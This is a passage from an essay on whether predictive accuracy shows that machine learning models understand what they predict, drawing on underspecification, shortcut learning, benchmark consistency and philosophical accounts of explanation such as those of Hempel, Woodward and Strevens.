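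They argue that training selects a network for patterns, not for particular images. A held-out patch from the first hospital has the same tumour patterns and staining as the training patches, so training has already selected the network to get such patches right, even though this one is new. A patch from the second hospital has the tumour patterns but different staining, so a correct output is partly prediction and partly accommodation. A pure prediction would need an input with no familiar patterns, and a correct answer would then be luck.

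To measure where an output falls between the two, Pizzochero and Ratti define a prediction score:

S = (1/√2) · (1/k) Σ ‖z(x) − z(x⁽ʲ⁾)‖

Here z(x) is a list of 512 numbers that the network computes for an image x just before its final answer, rescaled to have length 1. The sum runs over the k training images whose lists are closest to z(x), so S is an average distance. None of the numbers is negative, so two lists are at most √2 apart and S lies between 0 and 1. A score near 0 means the network represents the image much as it represents many training images.

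On patches from the second hospital, with k = 10, the median score was 0.11 for correct outputs and 0.19 for wrong ones. Nine in ten correct outputs scored below 0.21. Among correct outputs, confidence also fell steeply as the score rose. So the network did best on images that it represented as familiar, and correct outputs on unfamiliar images, which would count most strongly as predictions, were rare.

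Pizzochero and Ratti then checked ESM-2, a model from Meta that biologists use. It has 650 million parameters and fills in hidden parts of protein sequences. They took 300 proteins from database entries created in 2026, at least five years after the training data, and hid 15% of each sequence. The 5,583 correct outputs had a median score of 0.17 with k = 10. They measured distances to a sample of 10,000 older sequences because the full training set was too large, and a larger sample could only have lowered the scores.

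One objection is that this reasoning would make every scientific prediction count as accommodation. Even the bending of starlight depends on gravitational structure already present in the data Einstein had. Pizzochero and Ratti reply that general principles, such as the equivalence principle, also constrained the choice of general relativity, and these did not come from the data. By contrast, the constraints on a machine learning model are generic, so nearly everything it gets right about a new input comes from patterns in its training data.

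That answers the worry about Einstein, but the score may measure the wrong thing. With k = 1,000, the median for correct outputs was 0.18 on held-out patches from the first hospital and 0.19 on patches from the second. Pizzochero and Ratti take this as further evidence that the second hospital's outputs are mostly accommodation. But the score uses distances between the network's own representations, so a network that has learned to ignore staining will place the second hospital's patches close to the training patches. Its successes will therefore look more like accommodation the better it handles a new hospital.

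The disagreement is partly about a word, and the main practical point doesn't depend on it. Testing on held-out slides from the same hospital guards against fitting quirks of particular slides, which is the danger Hitchcock and Sober had in mind. But a network that relied on the hospital's staining would do just as well on those slides, so detecting that problem requires slides from somewhere else. Pizzochero and Ratti themselves conclude that confidence in a model is justified when it stays correct after the source of its inputs changes.

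### Would success be a miracle?

Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) adapted this no-miracles argument to AI. According to their version, the best explanation of a model's predictive success is that it accurately represents its target. They speak of "quasi-representation", because the model need not be *about* its target in the way that a map or a sentence is. Pizzochero and Ratti give the argument in terms of probability:

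1. If a model represents its target accurately, it will probably succeed.
2. If it does not, it will probably fail.
3. So if a model succeeds, it probably represents its target accurately.

The first two statements are not enough to establish the third. Suppose 95% of accurate models succeed and 5% of inaccurate ones do. If one model in a hundred is accurate, a successful model has only a 16% chance of being accurate, because most successes come from the much larger group of inaccurate models. The argument therefore depends on its term for how often models succeed overall. If half of all models succeed, and the 95% and 5% rates stay the same, then half of all models must be accurate, and a successful model has a 95% chance of being accurate.

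Pizzochero and Ratti criticize the original argument's notion of success, which counts only novel predictions. If these must be pure predictions in their sense, no model ever makes one. If any correct output on a new input counts, a model can succeed by picking up the hospital's staining, and its success is then no evidence that it represents tumours. They think success at a second hospital is better evidence, but that it too is mostly accommodation, which training explains without any miracle.

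The objection about staining is stronger because it directly challenges the second statement. A model that represents the wrong thing may often succeed on data from one source. Training is a less convincing explanation for success at a second hospital. Training on the first hospital's slides explains why the network does well on similar slides, but it explains success on differently stained slides only if the network learned something that both hospitals' slides have in common. This is roughly what Rowbottom and colleagues wanted to show. Their argument therefore has some force when a model succeeds across several different sources, although those sources could still share a misleading cue.

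### Freeborn's four conditions

One way to avoid inferring everything from a score is to say what must be going on inside the model. Freeborn holds that understanding "goes beyond mere capacity to predict", but keeps prediction at the centre. On this account, an agent (a person, a machine or even an organisation) understands a property of some system to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- Part of the agent works as an adequate model of some aspect of the system.
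- This internal model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the terms of the model to the system. A camera's way of turning light into pixel values is one such link.
- The agent can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

Freeborn's clearest example is a small network that learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. For instance, 110 + 5 = 115, which leaves 2. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and Freeborn trained the network on 60% of them. The network soon got nearly all the training pairs right while doing badly on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the held-out pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking".

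Freeborn then examined the scores the network gave each possible answer for every pair. If the network had memorised a table, a frequency analysis of these scores should show a diffuse spread. Freeborn instead found a few strong frequencies, as one would expect if the scores depended mainly on the sum of the two numbers. The rule is also far more compact than the table, since it fits on one line, while listing all the answers takes about 87,000 bits. The change depended on the training method, which penalised large parameters. According to earlier work that Freeborn cites, a network trained without that penalty goes on memorising indefinitely.

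This example supports relying on held-out scores, since the score on unseen pairs rose just when the network stopped memorising. But the pairs cover every case of this kind of addition, and no misleading cue works for all of them. Most phenomena are not like that. Freeborn also discusses a network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could reconstruct the positions of the discs from its internal activity, and changing that activity changed which moves it predicted.

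Freeborn concludes that deep networks often meet the four conditions, but in a fractured way. A typical network combines many rules, each reliable in its own region of inputs, with few general principles connecting them. Its internal variables rarely match the natural variables of the phenomenon, and a small change to an input can move it into a region where a different rule applies. Freeborn cites a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that the language models they examined did arithmetic with "a bag of heuristics" and had neither memorised the answers nor learned the general rule.

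Freeborn thinks patchworks are common because flexible networks can represent a great many of them, and training, which proceeds by small improvements, often reaches one first. Once the error is low, there is little pressure to reorganise. Freeborn thinks this explains why the same system can seem impressive on one task and shallow on another. Much human understanding is probably like this too, as when a physicist catches a ball without solving Newton's equations.

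The account's main weakness is that its conditions are too easy to meet. The harbour master's storm-warning rule arguably meets all four. It models one aspect of the weather, it tracks storms without storing past days, the dial connects it to the air, and anyone can derive a forecast from it. Few people would say that a rule with one parameter understands the weather. Freeborn can answer that understanding comes in degrees, and that this rule has very little because it compresses only one regularity and stays reliable under few changes.

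But a more elaborate storm model could do far better on both counts and still not predict what would happen if someone pushed the needle down. Freeborn deliberately leaves causal mechanisms out of the account. Freeborn mentions, but does not develop, a causal version that would require the model to predict the results of interventions as well as observations. Freeborn does not claim that the four conditions are enough for the strongest kinds of scientific understanding, especially those that involve explaining causes.

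## What a good held-out score leaves undecided

A year of accurate storm warnings is good evidence that the harbour master's rule will keep working in the same harbour, but much weaker evidence on other matters. A second rule with the same score might behave quite differently on another coast. The harbour master's rule might rely on a cue that would mislead anyone who acted on it, or leave out a real cause of storms. A good average could also hide unreliable answers to particular questions. These problems would remain even if the test score matched the expected loss exactly.

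### Models that tie

Breiman noticed that many different models often predict about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For example, he found 32 different solutions by retraining one small neural network.

When several models tie on held-out score, any of them will do for someone who only wants predictions for cases like the ones in the data. The choice between them matters when the cases change, or when someone wants to learn about the phenomenon from how a model works.

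D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with equally good held-out scores. One of their examples is a simulated epidemic that follows a standard set of equations, which divide a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R):

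dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. We can therefore estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β or D separately.

Suppose infections are growing at a rate of 0.1 a day. A model with a transmission rate β of 1.1 a day and an infectious period D of 1 day fits the counts, and so does one with β = 0.15 and D = 20. But about 0.4% of the population is infected at the peak in the first model, compared with about 30% in the second. The models also predict different outcomes if people halve their contacts, which would halve β. In the first model, the growth rate, β − 1/D, would drop to 0.55 − 1 = −0.45, and the epidemic would collapse.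 In the second, it would drop to 0.075 − 0.05 = 0.025, and the epidemic would keep growing.

Held-out counts from the same early weeks can't distinguish between these models, so choosing one requires outside information, such as a clinical study of how long patients stay infectious. D'Amour and colleagues note that forecasters whose models inform policy do use such information.

In the epidemic example, the starting values determine which of the tied models the fit produces. In neural networks, the choice can depend on the random seed, a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the starting parameters. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier at the time, on ImageNet, each with a different seed. On the ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points.

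The researchers then gave the copies stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe one aspect of a model's behaviour. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, average accuracy dropped to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was little help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Although the copies had similar scores on the ordinary images, two copies gave different answers to 16% of those images on average. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in more varied settings and positions, they disagreed on about half the images.

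Language models varied in a similar way. The researchers made 100 versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, that could work out which person a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the usual test, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do. The correlation between a version's gender associations and real employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

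The medical example from D'Amour and colleagues is more worrying because its stress test resembles something that could easily happen. They trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and all 15 had similar test scores. The records include the time of each blood test as well as its result, and patients who need close watching tend to have extra tests outside the morning routine. A model can use that timing to pick out patients whom doctors are already worried about, but another hospital may schedule its tests differently.

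To check for this, the researchers shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell and varied more between models. Two versions that differed only in their random seeds each changed many of their decisions, mostly at different points in the patients' records. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test. Models therefore didn't need the time of day to score well, and the ordinary score didn't show which ones relied on it.

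These models are all from 2020 or earlier and are small by current standards, so the numbers don't show how much today's systems vary from seed to seed. But if two models have the same expected loss, whatever their size, no estimate of that loss is a reason to prefer one of them.

### Cues that mislead

In the kidney example, a model could ignore the timing of tests without lowering its score. Sometimes, though, using a misleading cue improves the score, so training favours models that use it. Testing favours them too, because held-out examples from the same source contain the same cue, as with the staining in the tumour images. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model comes to rely on something that accompanies the right answer in the data but not in the situations that people care about.

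D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied strongly on ink. Doctors had drawn surgical markings around lesions they judged cancerous, and the markings were visible in the photographs. A doctor's judgement may rest on information that isn't in the photograph, so the most accurate possible model for those photographs would have to use the ink. But the classifier was meant to help doctors reach that judgement, which they do before drawing any markings.

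If a shortcut is the best way to predict the data, every well-trained model should share the defect. When several different solutions predict the data equally well, models trained by the same procedure fail in different ways. D'Amour and colleagues use this difference to distinguish the two problems.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known example of a misleading pattern. In the 1990s, researchers on a large project trained several kinds of model to estimate pneumonia patients' risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

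Another method in the project produced rules that people could read, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, though it looked absurd to doctors, who know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

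We can see with invented numbers why testing could not expose the problem. Suppose that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 5% die when treated in intensive care, but 20% would die if treated at home. A model that estimates a 5% risk for patients with asthma is correct in both the training data and the held-out data, because all of those patients went to intensive care. If the hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma go home because they have the lowest estimates, and 20% of them die. The 20% death rate appeared nowhere in the records, because no patient with asthma had been treated at home.

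The model accurately estimated how many such patients die under the care they currently receive. But the hospital needed to know how many would die if it sent them home, which is a question about an intervention. A more accurate model of the same records would have led to the same bad advice. An insurer forecasting next year's deaths under unchanged care, however, could rely on the asthma pattern.

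The team decided against using the neural network on patients and chose logistic regression, although it was less accurate. Removing asthma from the network's inputs would not have been enough. The team knew about the asthma pattern only because the other method had made it explicit, and the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a type of model that adds up a separate curve for each variable, plus terms for some pairs of variables. It was about as accurate as the best opaque methods they tried. Its curves again showed asthma lowering the risk, and a doctor could see this and correct it. So it is sometimes possible to avoid this mistake without accepting worse predictions. Someone must already know that asthma is dangerous, though, since the curves show only the pattern the model has learned.

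### When leaving out a cause improves prediction

The most accurate model can be one that is known to be incomplete. The statistician Galit Shmueli shows this with a short piece of algebra in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010).

Suppose that the yield of a field, y, depends on fertiliser, x₁, and water, x₂:

y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + noise

All three variables are measured from their averages, so the formula needs no constant. Farmers who use more fertiliser also tend to water more, and the correlation between the two is r. An analyst with data on n fields fits two models by least squares. The full model includes fertiliser and water, as in the true formula, and the small model includes only fertiliser. The analyst then uses each model to predict next season's yields on the same fields, with the same amounts of fertiliser and water.

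Neither model can predict the noise, whose variance is σ². Beyond that, there are two sources of error:

- **Estimation.** The analyst has to estimate each coefficient from noisy data, which adds σ²/n to the average squared error. The full model has two coefficients and the small model has one.
- **Omission.** The small model misses part of the effect of water. Fertiliser can stand in for a share r² of the variation in water, which leaves (1 − r²)Var(x₂). Multiplying by b₂² turns this into an error in yield.

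So the average errors, leaving aside the noise that both models face, are:

Full model: 2σ²/n

Small model: σ²/n + b₂²(1 − r²)Var(x₂)

The small model therefore predicts better on average when

b₂²(1 − r²)Var(x₂) < σ²/n

If b₂ = 0.5, r = 0.9, Var(x₂) = 1, σ² = 4 and n = 50, the left side is 0.25 × 0.19 × 1 = 0.0475 and the right side is 4/50 = 0.08. Leaving out water therefore improves the predictions, even though water increases the yield. The improvement is small, since the expected squared error, including noise, is 4.13 for the small model and 4.16 for the full one. But someone who chose strictly by expected loss would still choose the small model.

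This choice doesn't help a farmer who wants to know what more watering would do. Each extra unit of water adds 0.5 to the yield, but the small model has no term for water, which a reader could wrongly take to mean that water has no effect. The small model also overstates the effect of fertiliser, because its one coefficient absorbs much of the effect of water. If x₁ also has a variance of 1, that coefficient averages b₁ + 0.45. A farmer who added fertiliser without adding water would therefore gain less yield, on average, than the model predicts.

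The full model isn't much better with so few fields. Its estimate of b₂ is right on average, but the standard error is about 0.65, which is larger than the effect itself. Shmueli's inequality holds exactly when b₂ is smaller in absolute size than the standard error of its estimate. Leaving out a cause improves prediction when the data are too few or too noisy to measure its effect well. With 85 or more fields and everything else unchanged, the full model would predict better. So a variable may drop out of the best predictive model only because the sample was small.

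### Averages that hide inconsistency

A model that answers 97% of questions correctly might always fail on the same few questions, or it might occasionally fail on almost any of them. The score is the same in both cases, but people could plan around the failures much more easily in the first case.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of inconsistency in *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google benchmark of 544 simple questions about text and pictures. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. A model gets credit for a family only if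 it answers each of the four questions correctly four times, for a total of 16 correct answers in 16 tries.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. The best was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Faisal, it answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try and passed 92.4% of the families. The weakest of the 18 passed 18.6%.

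The single-try score does little to determine how many families of 16 answers a model passes. A model that gets 97% of answers right makes 0.48 errors per family on average. If no family had more than one error, 48% of the families would contain one and the model would pass only 52%. If the errors were concentrated in as few families as possible, it would pass 97%. If errors occurred at random, it would pass 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The leading models did much better than 61%, so their errors must cluster in certain questions or families.

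The models can answer most of these questions. When Kelly and colleagues gave credit for success within four tries, the top five models passed every family. But the strict score combines repeats of one question with variants of it, so it doesn't show how often a model answers one version reliably and fails on another. That failure would be more interesting to someone asking whether a model has grasped a general rule or has only a patchwork of rules like those Freeborn describes.

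Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, lists the two largest kinds as misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Extra reasoning helped much less on these questions than on text. Many of these errors are weak evidence about understanding, because someone who miscounts the mugs in a crowded picture may still understand what counting is.

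The questions aren't a fair sample of everyday tasks, either. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. We therefore can't infer from the results how often a leading model fails on ordinary requests, or that people are more consistent. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single try, below the best models' single-try scores.

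Older chatbots were far less consistent. *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids* (2025) tested several on questions from Japan's licensing exam for dietitians, ten times each. A version of Microsoft's Bing gave the most correct answers overall, but it was right all ten times on only 10% of the questions. Sessions with similar average scores often differed in which questions were answered correctly.

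### Would better test sets help?

Someone who thinks prediction is the right standard could accept all of these examples and conclude that people need better tests. For inconsistency, this is correct. Humanity's First Exam is a held-out test that includes each question more than once, in more than one form. Testing this way takes more work, and someone has to decide which variants count as the same question, but it measures the inconsistency that a single-try average misses. The test can also stay useful for some time, because Google has kept 432 of the 544 questions private.

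Better tests also catch some misleading cues. For example, slides from a second hospital can reveal that a model relies on staining. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, guards against a different shortcut by checking each candidate question without its image, to weed out those a model could answer from the words alone. Checks like these work when the designers suspect a particular cue or happen to test on data in which the cue fails.

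The asthma pattern would be much harder to catch. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test, and each could miss it:

- A test that scores subgroups separately would find the model accurate for patients with asthma.
- A test at another hospital would find the same thing, as long as that hospital also sends such patients to intensive care.
- A test that changes one detail of an input would show that adding asthma to a patient's record lowers the estimated risk. This exposes the pattern, but it counts as a fault only for someone who knows that the risk at home would rise.

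Records from a hospital that had treated some of these patients at home would show the danger, if the patients were otherwise similar. But such records would exist only if doctors had already given some patients the more dangerous treatment.

Ties are harder to resolve. A new test can eliminate some of the tied models, but the ones that remain can still differ in ways the test didn't measure. When D'Amour and colleagues compared their 50 image classifiers across several kinds of damaged image, they found no clear relationship between a copy's accuracy on one kind and its accuracy on another. Choosing the copy that is most accurate on pixelated images therefore does little to ensure accuracy on blurred ones. Some ties, such as the one between our world and the imaginary world in which the barometer's needle drives the weather, will remain after any test on recorded observations. The section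 "Counterfactual questions and what data can settle about them" explains why.

Researchers can look for models that tie on held-out data by training several copies and comparing their answers. Where the copies disagree, people have reason to distrust all of them. D'Amour and colleagues note that averaging such copies effectively lowers a system's confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Agreement is less informative, because copies trained by the same procedure may share a mistake.

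A better test set would not help the farmer who wants to know about water. Testing on more fields would only make the small model's advantage clearer. Testing on a different kind of farm wouldn't reverse it either. If both variables have a variance of 1 in the training data, and s is the standard error of the estimate of b₂, then the full model's expected squared error exceeds the small model's by

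(s² − b₂²)(x₂ − r·x₁)²

This is never negative when s is larger than b₂, whatever the amounts of fertiliser and water. With only 50 ordinary fields to learn from, the small model would on average predict at least as well even on an experimental farm that set fertiliser and water independently.

The analyst needs better data to *train* on. If 50 farmers chose how much to water their fields at random, regardless of how much fertiliser they used, the standard error would fall from about 0.65 to about 0.28. The full model would then predict better than the small one, and its estimate would give the farmer a rough idea of what more water would do.

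## What philosophers say explanation adds to prediction

A farmer with accurate yield forecasts may still not know what more watering would do. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what explanation adds to prediction. In the 1950s and 1960s, the dominant view was that explanation and prediction have the same logical form.

Carl Hempel held that explaining an event meant deriving it from laws of nature and the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on understanding gives the example of a metal bar that begins to rust. The premises describe the moisture in the air and the bar's composition, and state a law connecting these to rust. The same argument is a prediction if someone works through it before the bar rusts, and an explanation if they do so afterwards.

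Hempel was wary of the word "understanding", which he associated with a feeling. People can feel satisfied by a false explanation, as believers in conspiracy theories do, and unsatisfied by a true one. Most later philosophers agree that the feeling is weak evidence of understanding, but they think understanding is also a real achievement that people can test for.

The best-known objection to Hempel is about a flagpole. If a pole of height h stands on level ground and the sun is at an angle a above the horizon, the length of the pole's shadow is

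s = h / tan a

If a pole is 10 metres tall and the sun is 30° above the horizon, the shadow is about 17.3 metres long, and this calculation explains its length. But the formula can be rearranged to h = s × tan a, which gives the pole's height h from the shadow's length s and the sun's angle a. This second calculation uses the same law and equally true premises, so on Hempel's account it should explain the pole's height. It doesn't, because the shadow's length is not why the pole is 10 metres tall.

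Bas van Fraassen replied that whether a shadow can explain the height of the thing that casts it depends on the context. In his story, a man builds a tower just tall enough for its shadow to reach a particular terrace in the evening. A sensible answer to why the tower is that tall could mention the shadow. However, the man's wish for such a shadow led to the tower's height, and he had that wish before the tower existed. The story therefore does little to show that shadows explain the heights of the things that cast them.

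There are also apparent explanations that would not have allowed a prediction. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a disease of the brain, but most of them never do. Syphilis seems to explain a patient's paresis, though nobody could have predicted it from the infection. Hempel denied that the infection alone was an adequate explanation, because paresis so rarely follows it. His reply is at least consistent, so the flagpole is the more damaging case. It shows that people can often infer a cause from its effect as easily as the reverse, whereas explanations usually go only from cause to effect. The harbour master's barometer is similar, since its readings can be used to predict storms but don't explain them.

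### Five tests of understanding

On James Woodward's account, an explanation enables people to answer what-if questions about interventions. If someone sawed 2 metres off the flagpole, the shadow would shrink to about 13.9 metres. If someone shortened the shadow by banking up the ground where it falls, the pole would stay the same height. The height therefore helps to explain the shadow, but not the other way round. A person passes Woodward's test by answering such questions correctly, and understands more if they can do so for a wider range of changes.

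Finn Dellsén's test is similar but doesn't mention explanation. To understand a phenomenon, a person must grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what depends on what. The model should also show what the phenomenon does *not* depend on. For example, knowing that a shadow's length doesn't depend on the pole's colour is part of understanding shadows, even though it doesn't explain why this one is 17.3 metres long.

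Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding requires knowledge of a correct explanation. According to *Towards Ideal Understanding* (Hubert and Malfatti, 2023), he grants someone minimal understanding of why something happens if they have an approximately true belief that a certain factor explains it. The factor must make a difference to the outcome. Understanding improves as the person grasps more of the explanations and the connections between them, or as their grasp comes closer to scientific knowledge, which involves weighing an explanation against its rivals.

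In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) agrees that understanding requires a correct explanation, but argues that people can know an explanation without grasping it. One example is a physics student who has learned to draw the forces on a block sliding down a smooth slope. Gravity pulls the block straight down, the slope pushes on it at right angles to the surface, and the two forces add up to one that points down the slope. The student draws the slope's push correctly because the teacher has drilled this case, but in unfamiliar cases leaves such forces out or puts them in the wrong places.

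Strevens proposes that grasping a property is the ability to recognise instances of it. A person grasps the property better if they recognise instances more accurately or in a greater variety of cases, but help from other people doesn't count. The student therefore has only a slight grasp of the slope's push.

Henk de Regt judges a theory's intelligibility by how well scientists can use it. According to *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he counts a theory as intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". For example, the theory of light is intelligible to a physicist who sees at once that a lower sun means longer shadows. In de Regt's view, scientists understand a phenomenon only if they have an explanation of it based on an intelligible theory that is also consistent and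 fits the evidence.

*A contextual approach to scientific understanding* (De Regt and Dieks, 2005) adds that a theory can be unintelligible to scientists at one time and intelligible at another. In the 1920s, Erwin Schrödinger complained that Werner Heisenberg's quantum mechanics was unintelligible because it offered no picture of the atom. A physicist with enough practice in the mathematics might not need a picture to find the theory intelligible.

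Being able to use a theory is not enough for understanding the world. Hubert and Malfatti point out that someone can become an expert astrologer while regarding astrology as fantasy. De Regt can reply that astrology doesn't fit the evidence. But then astrology is ruled out by its predictive record, and the astrologer's skill is no different in kind from the physicist's.

### A student, an engineer and a lookup table

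These tests give different results when people apply them to the same case. Suppose a sealed steel tank holds 50 litres of nitrogen at 300 kelvin, or about 27 °C. The ideal gas law gives its pressure as

P = nRT / V

Here n is the amount of gas, R is a constant (8.314 in standard units), T is the temperature and V is the volume in cubic metres. If the tank contains 2 moles of nitrogen (about 56 grams), the pressure is 2 × 8.314 × 300 / 0.05, or roughly 100 kilopascals.

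A student, an engineer and a lookup table all give this figure. The student has memorised the formula and the molecular explanation, which is that pressure comes from molecules hitting the walls, and they hit harder and more often when the gas is hotter. But the student can't apply either to a situation the teacher hasn't covered. The engineer knows from years of working with tanks how pressure responds to heating, compression and leaks, but never learned the molecular theory. The table lists the pressure of 2 moles of nitrogen at thousands of combinations of temperature and volume.

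| Account | What it takes to pass | Student | Engineer | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodward | Answering what-if questions about interventions | Mostly fails | Passes | Needs a knowledgeable reader |
| Dellsén | Grasping a good model of what depends on what | Mostly fails | Passes, though the model omits molecules | Fails |
| Khalifa | Knowing a correct explanation | Passes | Passes | Fails |
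| Strevens | Grasping a correct explanation | Mostly fails | Passes for the gas law | Fails |
| De Regt | Seeing an adequate theory's consequences without exact calculation | Does not pass | Disputed | Fails |

The table comes closest to passing Woodward's test. Suppose someone asks what would happen if they heated the gas to 330 kelvin. At that temperature, one row lists 110 kilopascals and 50 litres, and another lists 100 kilopascals and 55 litres. In a rigid tank, the pressure would rise to 110 kilopascals. In a cylinder with a freely moving piston, the gas would expand to 55 litres and the pressure would stay at 100 kilopascals. Both rows are correct, but the table doesn't show which one applies. The engineer can choose the right row because they know what happens in each kind of container.

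The engineer is a difficult case for de Regt, who wants explanations to come from a theory. The engineer sees the consequences of the gas law without calculating, but the law by itself only summarises how gases behave. In *Experiments and Phenomenological Laws in Scientific Understanding*, Zhao and Wang argue against de Regt that such laws and experiments can provide explanatory understanding without a theory. The student's failure isn't quite conclusive either, because de Regt's criterion is a sufficient condition for intelligibility, and someone who doesn't meet it might still find the theory intelligible in another way.

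Khalifa's account is the most favourable to the student, but a well-known example from Bradford Skow seems to count against it. A strip of litmus paper turns red in acid, and Skow argues that someone can know the acid was responsible and still not understand the colour change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reply that people understand why their eyes water when they chop onions, even if they know nothing about the mechanism. If understanding always required knowing the mechanism, people would understand very little in everyday life.

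But the litmus example challenges the engineer's understanding, not the student's. The engineer knows that heating the gas raises its pressure but not how, while the student knows how but can't use the knowledge. People who disagree about which of them understands the gas better may value different things. Someone designing a tank needs the engineer's knowledge, and the student's explanation is of little use until the student can apply it to new cases.

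### Whether understanding has to be true

The ideal gas law is strictly false because it treats molecules as points that exert no forces on each other at a distance. For nitrogen, the error is well under 1% at ordinary pressures but large at several hundred times atmospheric pressure.

Catherine Elgin concludes from cases like this that understanding need not be "factive", meaning that its content need not be true. She compares such laws to a paint sample, which may differ slightly from jonquil yellow but still shows what the shade is like. Similarly, the gas law displays a feature that real gases nearly share. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, also holds that the crucial condition for understanding is intelligibility, not truth. He describes understanding as the ability to use a theory to predict how a system behaves, which brings him fairly close to those who equate understanding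 with predictive success.

Strevens has a way to keep the truth requirement. When physicists set the forces between molecules to zero, they can still derive the relationship between a gas's pressure and its volume. This shows that the forces make no significant difference to that relationship, and that claim is true. On this reading, a scientist who uses the law properly believes that the forces don't matter here, not that they are absent.

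This reply works well for the gas law, and it also explains why an expert needs to know where the law breaks down. It is less helpful when a theory's central object doesn't exist. In the eighteenth century, many chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. As Strevens notes, their theory still gave them reliable ways to detect what they called "dephlogisticated air", which we call oxygen. They could also correctly say that a candle would burn longer in it. On Woodward's test, that answer is a reason to grant them some understanding, but on Khalifa's, their belief that phlogiston explains burning gives them none, because it isn't even approximately true.

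### Understanding without an explanation

Peter Lipton argued that people can gain understanding without an explanation. One of his examples is Galileo's argument that, leaving aside air resistance, heavy bodies do not fall faster than light ones. If they did, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Both can't be true, so weight can't affect the speed. Someone who follows this argument sees that the result has to hold, although the argument does not show what causes it.

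A defender of explanation can reply that Galileo's argument leaves out why heavy and light stones fall at the same rate. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier stone, but the heavier stone is also harder to accelerate, and the two effects cancel out. Someone who knows this understands falling bodies better than someone who knows only the argument about the tied stones. But Lipton needs only the claim that the argument provides *some* understanding, which the reply doesn't refute.

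Practical skill may be another example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Lipton, suggests that a person might grasp how causes work by handling things directly, before representing any of it in thought. An engineer who always turns the right valve but can't say why would pass Woodward's test in practice. Khalifa's test would be harder to pass, because it requires believing that something explains the outcome.

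### Mathematical explanations

Some explanations depend on mathematics, and it isn't obvious how they fit Woodward's account. In the eighteenth century, Königsberg had seven bridges connecting four areas of land, and nobody could find a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. Leonhard Euler explained that a walker who passes through an area uses two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave, so only the areas where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg all four areas had an odd number, so no such walk was possible.

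Part of this explanation fits Woodward's account well. If the city had built an eighth bridge between two of the areas, only the other two would have had an odd number of bridges, and the walk would have been possible. But the explanation also depends on a theorem, and nobody can intervene on a theorem. Marc Lange argues that such explanations instead show that the outcome was more inevitable than any causal law could make it.

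Woodward has allowed that some explanations might answer what-if questions that don't involve an intervention. This could include explanations in mathematics. The number of handshakes between n justices, n(n − 1)/2, is always a whole number, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. No change to the world could make this false, but we can ask about a different formula. With n(n − 2)/2, five justices would give 7.5. The comparison shows that the result depends on the two numbers being consecutive.

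Anyone who drops the intervention requirement to cover mathematical explanations needs another way to tell which facts explain which. If the pole's shadow were shorter and the sun's angle were the same, it would be reasonable to conclude that the pole was shorter too. The intervention requirement rules this out as an explanation of the pole's height.

### Whether novel predictions are necessary

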